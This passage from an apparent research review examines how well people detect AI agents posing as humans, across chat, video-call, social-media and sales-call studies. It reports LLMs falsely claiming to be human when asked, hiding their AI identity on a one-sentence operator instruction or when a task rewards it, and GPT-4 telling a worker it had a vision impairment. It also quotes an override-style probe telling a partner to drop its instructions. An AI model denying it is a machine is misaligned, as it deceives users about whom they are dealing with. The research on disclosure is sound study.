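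Participants' written reasons are consistent with this. "Fast" was the most distinctive word in their comments both on agents they correctly called AI and on humans they mistook for AI. Other distinctive words in comments on those humans were "repeating" and "script". For agents that passed as human, distinctive words included "slang" and "emotions".

Participants' answers hardly followed the features that gave the agents away. The evidence that speed explains their answers is weaker. Given one teammate that participants called AI and one they called human, a model with all the features could tell which was which only 52.7% of the time. The effects of speed and conversational words would also not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing ten features at once. The written comments are separate evidence that speed mattered, though they may be justifications after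 the fact.

A classifier that used the same features, when given an agent and a human from groups outside its training data, rated the agent as more likely to be AI 98.3% of the time. In 149 groups with two humans and one agent, it picked out the agent in 95.3%, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. It did just as well without the reply times (96.6%), so the wording alone was enough to identify the agent.

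The classifier had learned from many labelled examples of these particular agents, whereas participants had one ten-minute chat and no feedback. It also had to recognise agents from only two prompts, which shared most of their instructions. Its success shows that the conversations contained enough information to identify the agents, but Yan and colleagues did not test whether an attentive person could learn to use that information. An operator could also remove the strongest cue by telling the agents to be less chatty.

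Operators can change an agent's speed just as easily. *Beyond Words* (Zhou and Hu, 2024) compared three versions of a ChatGPT-based agent that differed only in how they typed. In this small preliminary study, many users found the version that typed at full speed "unreal" and preferred one that paused and corrected itself. They least liked the version that paused without correcting itself, which they called "dumb" and "robotic". Users gave opinions of the agents but did not have to tell them from people. If operators add convincing pauses, people who rely on speed will fail to notice that they are talking to a machine.

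### Suspicion in groups without a machine

People who rely on cues that humans also show will sometimes suspect that a human is a machine. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, ran a four-day online discussion about Thanksgiving memories in November 2026 with 221 marketing students at a US university. Of the nine threads, three had only human participants, three included generic AI agents, and three included agents with personas based on the writing styles of Reddit users. Afterwards, the students answered a questionnaire about whether they thought anyone in their discussion was an AI. In the all-human threads, 61% thought so, compared with 66% in the threads with generic agents and 64% in those with personas.

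The 61% does not measure unprompted suspicion, because the researchers had told all the students at the start that AI agents might take part. The question also concerned the whole thread, so a student who suspected even one classmate would answer yes. Each all-human thread had about 24 students. If a student had an independent 4% chance of suspecting each of the 23 others, the chance of suspecting at least one would be 61%. The 61% is therefore compatible with a per-person false-alarm rate far below the 28% in the group chats.

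The presence of agents made little difference to how often students suspected an AI. Across both kinds of AI thread, 65% did, four points more than in the all-human threads. With about 70 questionnaires per condition, the 95% interval for that difference is roughly −10 to 18 points, so students may have had some ability to detect the agents that the study was too small to show.

Participants did have cues that machines were present. Agents wrote about a third of the comments in the threads they joined. In a discussion of personal memories, only 7% of the generic agents' comments contained words such as "I" or "my", compared with 94% for the agents with personas. Yet people were almost equally suspicious of the two kinds of agent.

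Speed was also a better cue here than in the group chats, because the researchers had set up their agents differently. In the all-human threads, nobody received a reply within five minutes, so a very quick reply was good evidence of an agent. But each student saw only one thread and could not know how long replies took in the others. People outside a study would also rarely know which kind of setup they were facing.

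### Video calls

On a video call, both the face and the voice can reveal that the speaker is a machine. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) recorded 200 video calls between Prolific workers and AI agents with synthetic faces and voices. The workers expected to talk to a "study representative" for at least ten minutes, in a friendly chat, a mock job interview, a party-planning session or a storytelling game. The agents had instructions to pass as human.

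After the call, 80.5% of participants said they had realised within 10 seconds that they were talking to an AI agent, and another 13.0% said it had taken 10 to 30 seconds. 1.0% said they had never realised. When asked what gave the agent away, participants most often described unnatural movement (18.0% of responses), the voice (16.1%), odd facial expressions (11.3%) and an appearance that was too perfect (11.1%).

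Delays came up in only 6.6% of responses, although the agents took an average of 3.79 seconds to start replying, compared with about a quarter of a second in ordinary English conversation. A pause that would go unnoticed in a text chat is very long on a call, so people could use the delay to tell that they are talking to a machine.

These times are unreliable because Barrington and colleagues told participants that they had been talking to an AI before asking how long it took them to realise, so hindsight may have biased their answers. One participant reported needing more than five minutes but wrote that the mouth and face had given the agent away "from the very beginning". That participant may have confused when a clue appeared with when they understood it.

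There were also no calls with human partners, so there is no false-alarm rate. A poor connection can make a real person freeze, lag or move out of time with the sound, and some participants might have called such a person an AI. The participants' most common rating for the face, the voice and the conversation alike was "quite realistic", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that most of them recognized the AI in ten seconds.

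Many participants probably did notice during the call, since warped mouths and four-second pauses are hard to miss, but the figure of 80.5% noticing within ten seconds is best read as an upper limit. The recordings are public, so other researchers could look for signs of suspicion in what participants said and did before they knew the truth. The figure may also soon be out of date, because Barrington and colleagues expect such agents to keep getting more realistic at a rapid pace.

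Barrington and colleagues ran existing detectors separately on the words, voices and video from the calls. Detection worked best on the words, which participants rarely mentioned. The best text detector had an error rate of 8% on agents from one of the two companies that supplied the faces and 23% on agents from the other. The audio and video detectors mostly did worse. As in the group chats, people made little use of the evidence in the wording, although on these calls they may not have needed it.

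### Checks of Twitter accounts

Researchers asked the people in these experiments about their suspicions. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) instead studied people who checked accounts on their own initiative. They used Botometer, a free service from Indiana University that scored Twitter accounts from 0 to 1 by how automated they seemed. Elmas analysed its server logs from September 2020 to June 2023. Without bulk queries, which came mostly from researchers and scripts, the logs contained 1,182,588 checks of 834,749 accounts. A check is one requester looking up one account on one day.

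Of the accounts that users checked, 85.3% were checked only once. The checked accounts were mostly established, with a median of 591 followers, compared with 154 for active Twitter accounts in general, and a median age of almost four years, compared with two. Only 4.4% were 30 days old or less, about half the general rate. Usernames that end in a long string of digits, which Twitter generates automatically and people are often told to distrust, were hardly more common among checked accounts (9.6%) than among active accounts (8.8%).

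Topic made a bigger difference. Users disproportionately checked accounts that dealt with politics, cryptocurrency or promotions. They seldom checked fan accounts, although many of them post heavily and repetitively, as people expect bots to do. This may partly reflect which accounts users saw, since most checked accounts wrote in English, and an English speaker who argues about politics may never come across a Korean pop fan account.

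Recent activity seems to have triggered some checks. On the day of their first check, 16.2% of accounts were posting at least twice their usual rate, compared with 10.9% on other days. Elmas could see only 1% of all tweets, so the true difference is probably larger.

Public disputes about bots also drew attention to particular accounts. Elmas counted 1,859 occasions on which at least five people checked the same account on the same day. The largest was on 5 August 2022, when 217 people checked Elon Musk's account during his legal fight with Twitter over the number of bots on the platform. That October, Musk blamed a "bot attack" for the result of a Twitter poll about Ukraine. Later that month, many people checked Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts on the same two days.

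Public talk of bots may prompt suspicion much as a researcher's question does, so even suspicion in real use may not always be unprompted. But the timing of these checks does not prove that Musk caused them, and news does not explain everyday checking well. Google searches for "twitter bots" and Botometer checks were both high in the same broad periods, but their month-to-month changes were unrelated.

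Most of the accounts that people checked did not look automated. Their median Botometer score was 0.35. Only 16.5% scored 0.8 or more, which Botometer users conventionally treat as bot-like, while 31.5% scored 0.2 or less, which they treat as human-like. Accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day scored higher, with a median of 0.63 and 28.3% in the bot-like range. By August 2026 the platform had suspended 22.3% of these accounts, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts. Checks by several people were thus a better sign of automation than a check by one person, but still far from reliable.

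Among these heavily checked accounts, those mainly replying to others on the day had a median score of 0.48, compared with 0.67 for those mainly retweeting. Elmas suggests that when crowds check a combative opponent, the opponent is usually human.

Someone may check an account because they suspect it is a bot, are curious or want to prove that it belongs to a person, so a check alone doesn't show what they believe about the account. Botometer let users label an account after checking it, and more than 60% of the 5,710 labels were "human". Many who explained that label said that the account was their own or belonged to someone they knew. But those who left labels were a small, self-selected group, and Elmas argues that most checks concerned other people's accounts.

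The logs do not record how many people saw an account and had no doubts, so they cannot provide a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. Botometer's score is only an estimate from a classifier that counts partly automated accounts as bots. Comparing heavily checked accounts with other checked accounts also does not show whether checked accounts were more automated than unchecked ones.

Users who labelled an account a bot most often cited its posting rate (15.3%), its political content (12.9%) or its repetition (12.0%). The logs end in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release and before most LLM-based bots appeared. An LLM can easily word every post differently, so repetition is probably a weaker cue now than it was then.

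## Asking the other party whether it is a machine

Someone who is unsure whether a partner is a machine can ask instead of weighing cues. An identity question is anything a person says to find out whether the partner is a machine, from "Are you a bot?" to a request for a video call. Identity questions may fail to expose a machine because people don't ask them or because the machine gives a false answer.

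*RealityTest* (2026) is a project at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues surveyed people about times when they had been unsure whether they were talking to a machine, collected the questions people would ask, and put those questions to LLMs.

### When people recall being unsure

In March 2026, the researchers asked a representative sample of 503 people in the UK about times they had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, and 315 people (62.6%) recalled one. Of these 315 experiences, 284 (90.2%) were in customer service, 13 were on social media and 3 were in dating.

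These figures do not show where machines most often pass as people. Respondents could recall only the partners they had doubted, and most people probably contact companies more often than they chat with strangers on dating apps.

Some of the partners whose identity was in doubt were probably human. The researchers also read 50 Reddit threads about uncertain identity to cover rarer and riskier cases, and a few describe false alarms. One user wrote that a match had taken them for a bot and stopped replying. Another thread was about call centre workers who were tired of being mistaken for AI.

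The survey also asked people whether they had tried to find out if they were dealing with a machine, and what happened when they did. Gausen and colleagues do not report the answers, which would have been the study's closest measure of how often people ask in real life.

### How people ask

In April 2026, 784 people in 49 countries typed or recorded questions meant to find out whether they were talking to a person or a machine, in English, Spanish, French, Hindi or Mandarin. Each responded to four imaginary conversations. In one, "Charlie" from a children's charity texts to ask for a monthly donation and replies warmly and almost instantly. Participants were told that they were starting to wonder whether Charlie was a real person, and were asked what they would say next to find out.

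The researchers sorted the 3,152 responses into five types, mostly with the help of an LLM.

| Type of response | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 30.9% | "Are you human or an AI chatbot?" |
| Question about the partner's life or background | 18.0% | "Are you married?" |
| Request for something a machine might not manage | 10.7% | "Can we video call?" |
| Attempt to exploit a known weakness of LLMs | 3.2% | Telling the partner to drop its instructions and give a pancake recipe |
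| No explicit probe | 37.3% | "Can you tell me where you got my number from?" |

The first figure is the share of responses that asked directly, although *RealityTest* presents it as the share of people. Each participant gave about four responses, so the share of people who asked directly at least once was probably higher. It would be about 77% if each participant's choices were independent across scenarios.

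The direct type is also broad. It includes requests for a human agent, such as "Can I speak to a real person please?", and assertions such as "Definitely a bot." People who say these things may already have decided that they are talking to a machine.

Some of the 37% who did not probe had misread the task and wrote, for instance, that they would ask if it was an AI. Others continued the conversation, ended it or checked the story. Checking the story may be the better choice with Charlie, because a human can run a fake charity appeal as well as a machine.

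Direct questions were least common in the scenarios about dating, scams and social media. With a dating match, people were more likely to ask for something like a video call, probably because a real match might take offence at being called a bot. In the scam scenarios, the money at stake may have distracted people from who was asking for it. Still, the scenario explained little of the variation. Always guessing the most common type would be right for 37.3% of responses, and a statistical model given the scenario was right for 42.6%. Participants' language, age and experience with AI improved predictions even less.

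The conversations were imaginary, so the study doesn't measure how often people ask in real ones. The instructions gave participants a suspicion and told them to act on it, whereas a real customer or dater has to become suspicious and decide to act without prompting. The share of people who question a real machine directly is therefore almost certainly well below 31%. Among people who already have doubts, the share could be higher, since an annoyed customer may demand a human at once, or lower, since a dater may not want to risk losing a real match.

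Participants also wrote a single message and received no reply, so their responses cannot show whether people would press the point after an evasive answer or believe a denial. Most participants used AI every day (64% to 91%, depending on the language), so they may have known more about its weaknesses than the average customer.

There is some evidence from live chats in an online guessing game that AI21 Labs ran and Jannai and colleagues reported on. AI21 Labs found that many players tested their partners for limitations they had noticed in ChatGPT. But these players, too, had been told to look for a bot. Companies could use their own support transcripts to measure how often customers ask, unprompted, whether they are talking to a machine. Gausen and colleagues suggest that the questions they published could be used to train software to recognise when someone asks this.

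### What the machines answer

The researchers gave 17 text models and 6 speech models a role, such as a bank's customer service representative, but didn't instruct them on whether to admit to being an AI. They then asked each model the participants' direct questions. Another LLM sorted the replies into admissions, claims to be human and evasions, and its labels closely matched those of human graders on a sample of 305.

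The share of replies that identified the speaker as an AI ranged from 8% to 92% across text models and from 10% to 57% across speech models. The table gives the estimates for some of these models.

| Model | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | – |
| GPT-Audio | – | 57% |
| Voxtral Small | 54% | 48% |
| Grok 4 | 41% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 30% |
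| GPT-4o | 13% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% | 10% |
| Mistral Large | 8% | – |

Of all the graded replies, 44.7% were admissions, 35.0% were false claims to be human and 20.3% were evasions. LLMs have denied being machines since at least March 2023, when GPT-4 told a hired worker during a safety test that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment, as Agrawal recounts in *Guilty until proven human*.

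The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation in answers than the choice of model did, at 26% versus 18% in text and 37% versus 10% in speech. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI only about 40% of the time when asked the least effective questions. Earlier tests, including the same team's *Disclosure By Design* (2026), used small sets of questions that did not come from ordinary users, which could make a model look much more or less honest than users would find it.

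The direct type is broad, which may explain part of this effect. When a customer asks to speak to a real person, a model can agree to arrange it without admitting that it is a machine. The researchers also put each question to the models in every scenario, so a question written for a charity worker could turn up in a dating chat, where it may have made little sense.

The setting also mattered, although none of the roles included an instruction to hide anything. Text models admitted to being an AI in 17% of replies in dating scenarios, 23% in scams and 28% on social media, compared with about 40% in customer service and 72% when the model was collecting information. People were also least likely to ask directly in the first three settings.

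In customer service, if 31% of customers with doubts ask directly and 40% of those who ask get an admission, asking once would confirm to roughly 12% of customers with doubts that they are talking to a machine. If one conversation in ten raises a doubt, that is about 1.2% of all customers who talk to the machine. The figure would be higher if customers asked again or tried a different kind of question.

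Operators can make models admit to being an AI less often by adding one sentence to their instructions. Gausen and colleagues varied the operator's instructions for the three highest-scoring text models and the three highest-scoring speech models, in English only. These models admitted to being an AI in 75% to 91% of replies without a role and 52% to 78% with one. When the operator added a sentence telling them to conceal it, they did so in only 3% to 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% without a role to under 5% with the added sentence. The researchers did not test the lower-scoring models this way, and they do not report how many of the replies that did not admit to being an AI were lies and how many were evasions.

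A longer conversation before the question had no consistent effect on how often a model admitted to being an AI. After 20 turns, the same model might admit it more often, less often or equally often, depending on the topic.

The roles in RealityTest gave the models no particular reason to lie. *Is This a Bot?*, a 2026 workshop paper by Wynne, tested eight flagship LLMs on tasks that could give them one. All eight concealed that they were AI when an operator explicitly told them to. With no instruction, seven claimed to be human if the task rewarded it. An agent that has to book as many sales appointments as possible could face the same incentive, even if its operator never thought about disclosure.

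Rates for particular models go out of date quickly. The models in RealityTest date from spring 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI released a newer one, GPT-5.6 Sol, that July, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 suggests that a developer can change this behaviour greatly between models. The tendency to obey instructions to conceal being a machine looks more general, since every model that either study tested for it showed this tendency.

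### What developers' rules say

According to Wynne, developers' model specifications, platforms' usage rules, and disclosure laws in the EU and the US share the idea that anyone dealing with an AI should know it is one. The details allow exceptions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, includes a rule against lying to users. In the October 2025 version, this rule is a default that a developer building a product on the model can override with an explicit instruction, but not by implication.

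OpenAI illustrates the rule with a company that does not want customers to know which model its bot runs on. The approved reply withholds the model's name but includes the words "I'm just a bot named Fred," so the example does not settle whether a developer may have Fred claim to be human. OpenAI adds that using a model's output to mislead people may violate its usage policies, and that it may act against the accounts of developers who break them. OpenAI's enforcement staff therefore decide, and they see the case, if at all, only after the person who asked has received an answer.

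Under the same rule, an OpenAI model should not claim to be human merely because it has been given a role, since a role is at most an implicit instruction. Models don't always follow the rules, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, not a claim that OpenAI's models already comply. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

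Role-play complicates a rule that a model must always admit to being an AI. A user who asks an LLM to play a wizard is not deceived when the wizard claims to be real. *Disclosure By Design* therefore sorts questions by what the user wants to know. A question that merely assumes human experience does not require the model to disclose that it is an AI. If the user steps outside the story to check, by asking "you're still an AI, right?", for example, the model should drop the role and confirm that it is. It should also admit to being an AI when the user asks directly while pressing it to say it is human.

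The distinction depends on whether the user chose the pretence. Someone who asks a chatbot to play a wizard chose it and can end the game at any time, whereas a customer never agreed to let an automated support agent pose as a person.

### What a yes or a no is worth

How much an answer reveals depends on how often machines and humans each give it. RealityTest measured only machines, so the human rates have to be assumed. Suppose that 5% of partners are machines and that, among humans, one in 1,000 jokingly claims to be an AI, 5% dodge the question and the rest truthfully say they are human. The table shows the chance that a partner is a machine after each answer. In the middle column, machines answer in the proportions RealityTest found overall, and in the last column they always deny being an AI.

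| Answer | Machines answer as in RealityTest | Machines always deny it |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I am an AI" | 96% | 0% |
| Evasion | 18% | 0% |
| "No, I am human" | 1.9% | 5.3% |

A "yes" is nearly conclusive if people hardly ever say it falsely. That assumption seems safe in customer service, where staff have little reason to pretend to be machines, but less safe in a flirtatious chat. If one person in 100 answered "yes" as a joke, the 96% would drop to 70%.

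If operators leave their machines to answer as they did in RealityTest, a "no" lowers the chance that the other party is a machine from 5% to 1.9%. For someone who already thought a machine as likely as not, it lowers the chance from 50% to 27%. If the machines always deny being AI, as the agents in Gressel and colleagues' scam study did, a "no" is no evidence that the other party is human, and the suspicious person's estimate would be 51%.

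Real settings contain both operators whose machines admit to being machines and operators whose machines deny it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 dating matches are machines, and half of these always admit it when asked while the other half always deny it. If someone asks all 1,000 matches, 25 machines admit it and the other 25 remain among the 975 matches who claim to be human. The chance that any given one of these 975 is a machine is 2.6%, down from 5% before asking, but the remaining machines all belong to operators who want to hide them. A person who takes a denial as proof and stops checking may be worse off than one who never asked.

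Evasion is evidence of a machine in the table only because of the assumption that 5% of humans dodge the question. If human staff dodged it as often as the machines did, for instance because they were copying replies from a script, an evasive answer would not help tell the two apart. Asking human support staff the same questions would replace the assumed rate with a measured one.

Asking the other party for a demonstration, such as a video call, relies less on its honesty than asking whether it is a machine. An operator can make an agent deny being an AI with a one-sentence instruction, but needs a synthetic face and voice to get it through a video call. A refusal is weak evidence of a machine, because many people would rather not appear on camera. A completed call is stronger evidence of a human, but not proof. Barrington and colleagues' agents could hold video calls, and a few participants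 reported needing minutes to realise they were talking to a machine.

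## Customer service and sales calls

Customer service accounted for 90% of the uncertain encounters that people recalled in the RealityTest survey. It also suits large experiments, because companies make thousands of similar calls and record how each one ends. In the most useful design, a company randomly assigns customers to a human, an undisclosed machine, or the same machine with a disclosure at the start. It then compares how often customers in each group buy, hang up or ask for someone else.

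Nobody mentions machines to the customers in the undisclosed group, so the experiment cannot prompt their suspicion. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any large difference in behaviour must come from the caller or the disclosure. However, purchases are only indirect evidence of detection, because a customer who recognises the machine may buy anyway.

### Loan calls with and without disclosure

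The best-known experiment of this kind predates LLM voice agents. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to highly structured sales calls from chatbots or human workers. According to Leeuwis, in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, a summary on a marketing site, the company was an online lender in Asia, and the customers had good credit and had repaid 11 of their 12 monthly instalments. Leeuwis also reports that the caller offered to renew the loan on promotional terms that expired after 24 hours.

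Two groups of customers heard from human callers, one from the weakest fifth of the company's staff and the other from the best fifth. The bot called the other four groups and disclosed that it was a machine at the start of the call, after the conversation, after the customer's decision, or never.

The undisclosed bot sold as well as the best staff and four times as well as the weakest. When the bot said at the start of the call that it was a bot, the purchase rate fell by 79.7%, to slightly below that of the weakest staff. Leeuwis reports that more than 56% of customers hung up after the disclosure, and that the purchase rate was still low after correcting for the hang-ups. Customers also thought the same bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic when it disclosed what it was.

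As a direct measure of recognition, Leeuwis also reports that 97% of the company's customers did not recognise that they were speaking to a machine, which would be a hit rate of 3%. But Leeuwis does not explain how the company measured this or whether these customers took part in the experiment, and gives no figure for how many customers mistook the human callers for machines.

### Estimating detection from purchases

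Purchase rates can also give a rough estimate of how many customers noticed the bot. Luo and colleagues did not make this calculation, which rests on assumptions that their experiment did not test. Let H be the purchase rate with human callers, U the rate with the undisclosed bot and D the rate with the bot that discloses at the start. Suppose that a share p of customers notice the undisclosed bot and then buy at the same rate as customers who were told, while everyone else buys as they would from a human. Then:

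U = (1 − p) × H + p × D

Solving for p gives:

p = (H − U) / (H − D)

Suppose a human sells to 20 of every 100 customers, the undisclosed bot to 18 and the disclosed bot to 4. The undisclosed bot makes 2 fewer sales than the human. It would have made 16 fewer if every customer had noticed it was a bot, so the estimated share who noticed is 2/16, or 12.5%.

In the loan calls, the undisclosed bot sold about as well as the best staff, so the estimate of p is close to zero, but it is very imprecise. If the six groups were about equal in size, each had a little over 1,000 customers. If a fifth of customers bought from the best staff and a fifth from the undisclosed bot, the difference between the two rates would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Dividing by the 16-point gap between H and D gives a margin of about 22 points for p. If only a tenth had bought from each, the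 margin for p would be about 33 points.

The sales figures therefore fit a hit rate of 3%, but could also fit one of 20%. If 3% of customers had noticed they were talking to a bot and acted as if they had been told, the bot's sales would have fallen by only 2.4%, far too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

### What could make the estimate wrong

The weakest assumption is that the bot and the human sell equally well when customers do not recognise the bot. Sales skill varies widely even among people, with a fourfold gap between the lender's best and weakest staff. If the bot is compared with the weakest staff, the formula gives a large negative share, which is impossible.

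The best staff are a better comparison, but an unrecognised bot might outsell even them, since it never tires or departs from the script. If so, a sizeable minority of customers could have noticed the bot and brought its sales down to the level of the best staff. The calls were highly structured, which left less room for differences in skill. This makes it more plausible here than in an open conversation that an unrecognised bot would sell about as much as the best staff. A company could test this by having people read the bot's replies aloud, so that customers hear the same words in a human voice.

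Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese online lender that used both human and AI callers to collect debts. In one randomised comparison, AI callers handled half of the overdue debts for the first four days of calls, while humans handled the other half. On the first day, the AI callers collected about a third less than the humans. In the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay if the caller was an AI.

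Part of this shortfall probably came from the software's limits rather than from borrowers detecting a machine. *Better than Human?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the software sorted borrowers' replies into five categories and ended the call with stock phrases if none fitted. A human caller under the same limits would probably also have collected less.

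The formula also assumes that customers who notice behave like customers who were told. Luo appears to accept this in Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don't reveal it's a chatbot* (2020), where he says sales can fall by nearly 80% if customers realise they are talking to a robot or if the bot discloses it. But the experiment only tested disclosure. Customers told at the start knew before they heard the offer, whereas someone who works it out halfway through may already want the loan. If a customer works it out after deciding, the sales figures are unaffected.

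The debt calls give another reason to doubt that noticing a caller is a machine has the same effect as being told so. The 2024 version describes the AI's voice as "easily recognized as not human", yet borrowers were no more likely to hang up on it within ten seconds than on a human. Either they took longer than ten seconds to recognise it, or they recognised it and stayed on the line. In both cases, counting early hang-ups would not have detected that they recognised it.

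The table starts from the example of 20, 18 and 4 sales per 100 customers and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Estimated share who noticed |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 12.5% |
| An unrecognised bot would sell to 24 in 100 | 30% |
| An unrecognised bot would sell to 18 in 100 | 0% |
| Customers who notice still buy at a rate of 12 in 100 | 25% |
| One in five customers misses the disclosure and buys as if it had not been made | 10% |
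| One in ten customers takes the human callers for bots | 21% |

The effect of disclosure also depends on the service. In *Trust me, I'm a bot*, Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt simulated customer service chats in two experiments. When the service was highly important to customers, disclosure reduced their trust, which made them less willing to stay with the company. When the chatbot failed to solve the problem, disclosure made customers more willing to stay. The estimate does not work in that case, because it relies on customers reacting badly to a machine. A company also cannot use the 79.7% from loan sales to estimate detection at its own help desk.

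### Human staff taken for machines

The last row of the table covers false alarms, in which customers take human callers for machines. Suppose that a share h of customers recognize the bot as a machine, a share f take the human callers for machines, and suspicion lowers sales equally in both cases. The formula then gives (h − f) / (1 − f) instead of the hit rate h. With the group-chat rates of 32% and 28%, it would give about 6%. An estimate of zero therefore means only that customers suspected the bot no more often than they suspected the staff.

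Suspicion appears to harm human staff too. University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* describes experiments by marketing professor Noah Castelo and colleagues, who randomly assigned participants to humans or chatbots in settings such as coffee shops and hotel bookings. They told some participants that their chatbot was a human. Participants who believed they were dealing with a bot rated the service lower, whether or not they were right. They most often thought that companies automate for their own benefit rather than the customer's.

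The penalty could be outweighed, because a bot that was much faster than a human and answered every question got higher ratings than the human. Slow or scripted human staff who sound like machines lack these advantages. An employee may get a poor rating for sounding like a machine and never learn why, unlike the call-centre workers in RealityTest's Reddit threads, who knew that callers took them for AI.

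Customers may also treat human staff differently if they take them for machines. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) studied a support chat in which a chatbot handled simple requests and employees handled the rest behind the same interface. In a randomised field experiment, customers who learned that humans were involved wrote in a style closer to the one they would use with a person. A second experiment suggested that they did so to make a good impression. This made more work for the employees, because the chatbot could handle fewer of these messages by itself.

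Customers who had not heard about the employees were thus probably writing to some of them as if to a machine. The interface had encouraged this mistake, so the result does not show how often customers misjudge a person who is openly presented as one. It does suggest that a company could measure what customers believe without asking them, by checking whether their messages to an undisclosed bot more closely resemble messages to known humans or to known bots. A change of style partway through a chat would also suggest when the customer became suspicious, which a purchase would not.

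This measure would need care, because customers also adapt to the replies they get. They may shorten their messages because the other party, human or machine, misunderstood a long one.

### When disclosure changes little

Disclosure had a much smaller effect on Chinese truck drivers than on the loan customers. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, ran a field experiment with 11,000 drivers on YunYou Freight, a platform that matches drivers with loads. A voice chatbot called the drivers about available work. When it said at the start that it was a chatbot, drivers were about 11% less likely to respond.

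The 11% drop in responses may understate how much drivers minded talking to a machine, because some may already have known that the undisclosed caller was one. If nobody had recognised it, the drop would mean that knowing reduces responses by 11%. But the same drop would appear if knowing halved the response rate and about 88% of drivers had already recognised the bot, because only the other 12% would learn anything from the disclosure. Having human dispatchers call a comparison group would help to separate these explanations, but Xu and colleagues compared only versions of the bot.

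They also tested a version with interjections and filler words such as "um". It raised the response probability by over 5.6%, the length of conversations by 24.9% and the probability that drivers intended to accept an order by 10.1%. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* reports that the benefit appeared similar when the bot disclosed what it was. Drivers may have found the more natural speech easier to deal with, so an operator's better results with a human-sounding voice are not evidence that anyone mistook the bot for a person.

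A direct question can help to distinguish customers who already know they are talking to a machine from those who do not care. Van der Goot, Koubayová and van Reijmersdal (2024), in *Understanding users’ responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots*, asked such a question after a simulated support chat. In June 2021, 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, complained to a fictional delivery service that their pizza was cold and the wrong one. A scripted chatbot named Sara apologised and offered a full refund. Sara's greeting included the words "a chatbot" for about half of the participants.

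| Who participants thought was there | Undisclosed chatbot | Disclosed chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Non-human | 67% | 81% |
| Human | 27% | 14% |
| Did not know | 6% | 5% |

Most participants identified the undisclosed chatbot as a machine, but their answers were prompted. The question offered three labels for a machine ("computer", "artificial intelligence" and "chatbot") and only one for a human, which may have raised the number who chose a machine. The study included no human agents for comparison, so it has no false-alarm rate (how often participants mistake a human for a machine).

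Participants often missed the disclosure. Only 24% of those in the disclosed group remembered the greeting that contained the word "chatbot", while 55% chose the version without it. Missed disclosures also affect the purchase-based estimate, because D is supposed to be the purchase rate among customers who know they are talking to a machine. A spoken disclosure that makes half the customers hang up is clearly harder to miss than two words in a written greeting.

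van der Goot and colleagues conclude that the disclosure had no significant effect on what participants thought they were talking to. Their test covered all three answers together. The share who said "human" was about 13 points lower with disclosure, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 24 points, so the disclosure probably helped somewhat.

They also interviewed eight people aged 24 to 26, who used the undisclosed version first. Seven were quite sure that Sara was not human. They mentioned the fast replies, the repeated questions and the faultless grammar. The operator of an LLM agent can now largely remove these clues.

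### Field tests of LLM voice agents

LLMs can answer questions that the bots in these experiments could not have answered, so people may recognize current systems less often than the experiments found. Companies have allowed field experiments with newer voice agents, such as the AI job interviewers in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), but testing whether people notice they are talking to a machine requires a group that isn't told.

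Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a trial of an LLM agent that phones customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. Half of the planned 8,000 customers would hear the agent give its name and the purpose of the call. The other half would also hear a sentence explaining why an AI was calling, for example because it could offer earlier appointments. The main outcome is whether the customer books an appointment. The researchers also planned to record transfers to human staff, call length and, if available, the share of calls that ended without success in under a minute.

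Short calls could show a reaction to the agent, but the design does not separate detecting an AI from other reasons for hanging up. An introduction that explains why an AI is calling also discloses that the caller is an AI. If the standard introduction leaves this out, the trial compares disclosure plus a justification with no disclosure, and a good justification could hide the harm done by disclosure. If both introductions mention the AI, customers have nothing left to detect. The plan also has no group called by humans, which would show how many people hang up early simply because they do not want the call.

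Companies that sell voice agents make stronger claims with less evidence. Coval's *Voice AI Report 2026* says the "bot recognition drop-off rate", the share of users who hang up when they realise they are talking to an AI, is falling sharply across the industry. The rate could fall because callers mind less or because fewer of them notice.

In Sixth Tone's *How AI-Powered Voice Bots Flooded China's Telemarketing Industry*, the maker of a bot named Guiyu claims that most customers fail to identify it as a bot within ten rounds of questions and answers. Sales calls often end sooner than that, and the customers who hang up early may include those who noticed fastest. A count based only on conversations that last ten rounds would leave them out.

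### Known cases on the phone

Individual cases can show how long recognition takes, but not how common it is. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (May 2026) reported on a call to an ABC Radio host in Brisbane shortly before a live broadcast. The caller gave its name as Daniel, tried to discuss a property sale, and did not initially disclose that it was an AI. The host said it took her several minutes to realise she was not speaking to a person.

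The report does not identify the clue that gave Daniel away. The host also estimated the time from memory after she knew the truth, so hindsight may have shortened or lengthened her estimate. Still, several minutes would be too late in many sales calls. Choi and colleagues note that customers in the loan experiment responded to the offer within one minute.

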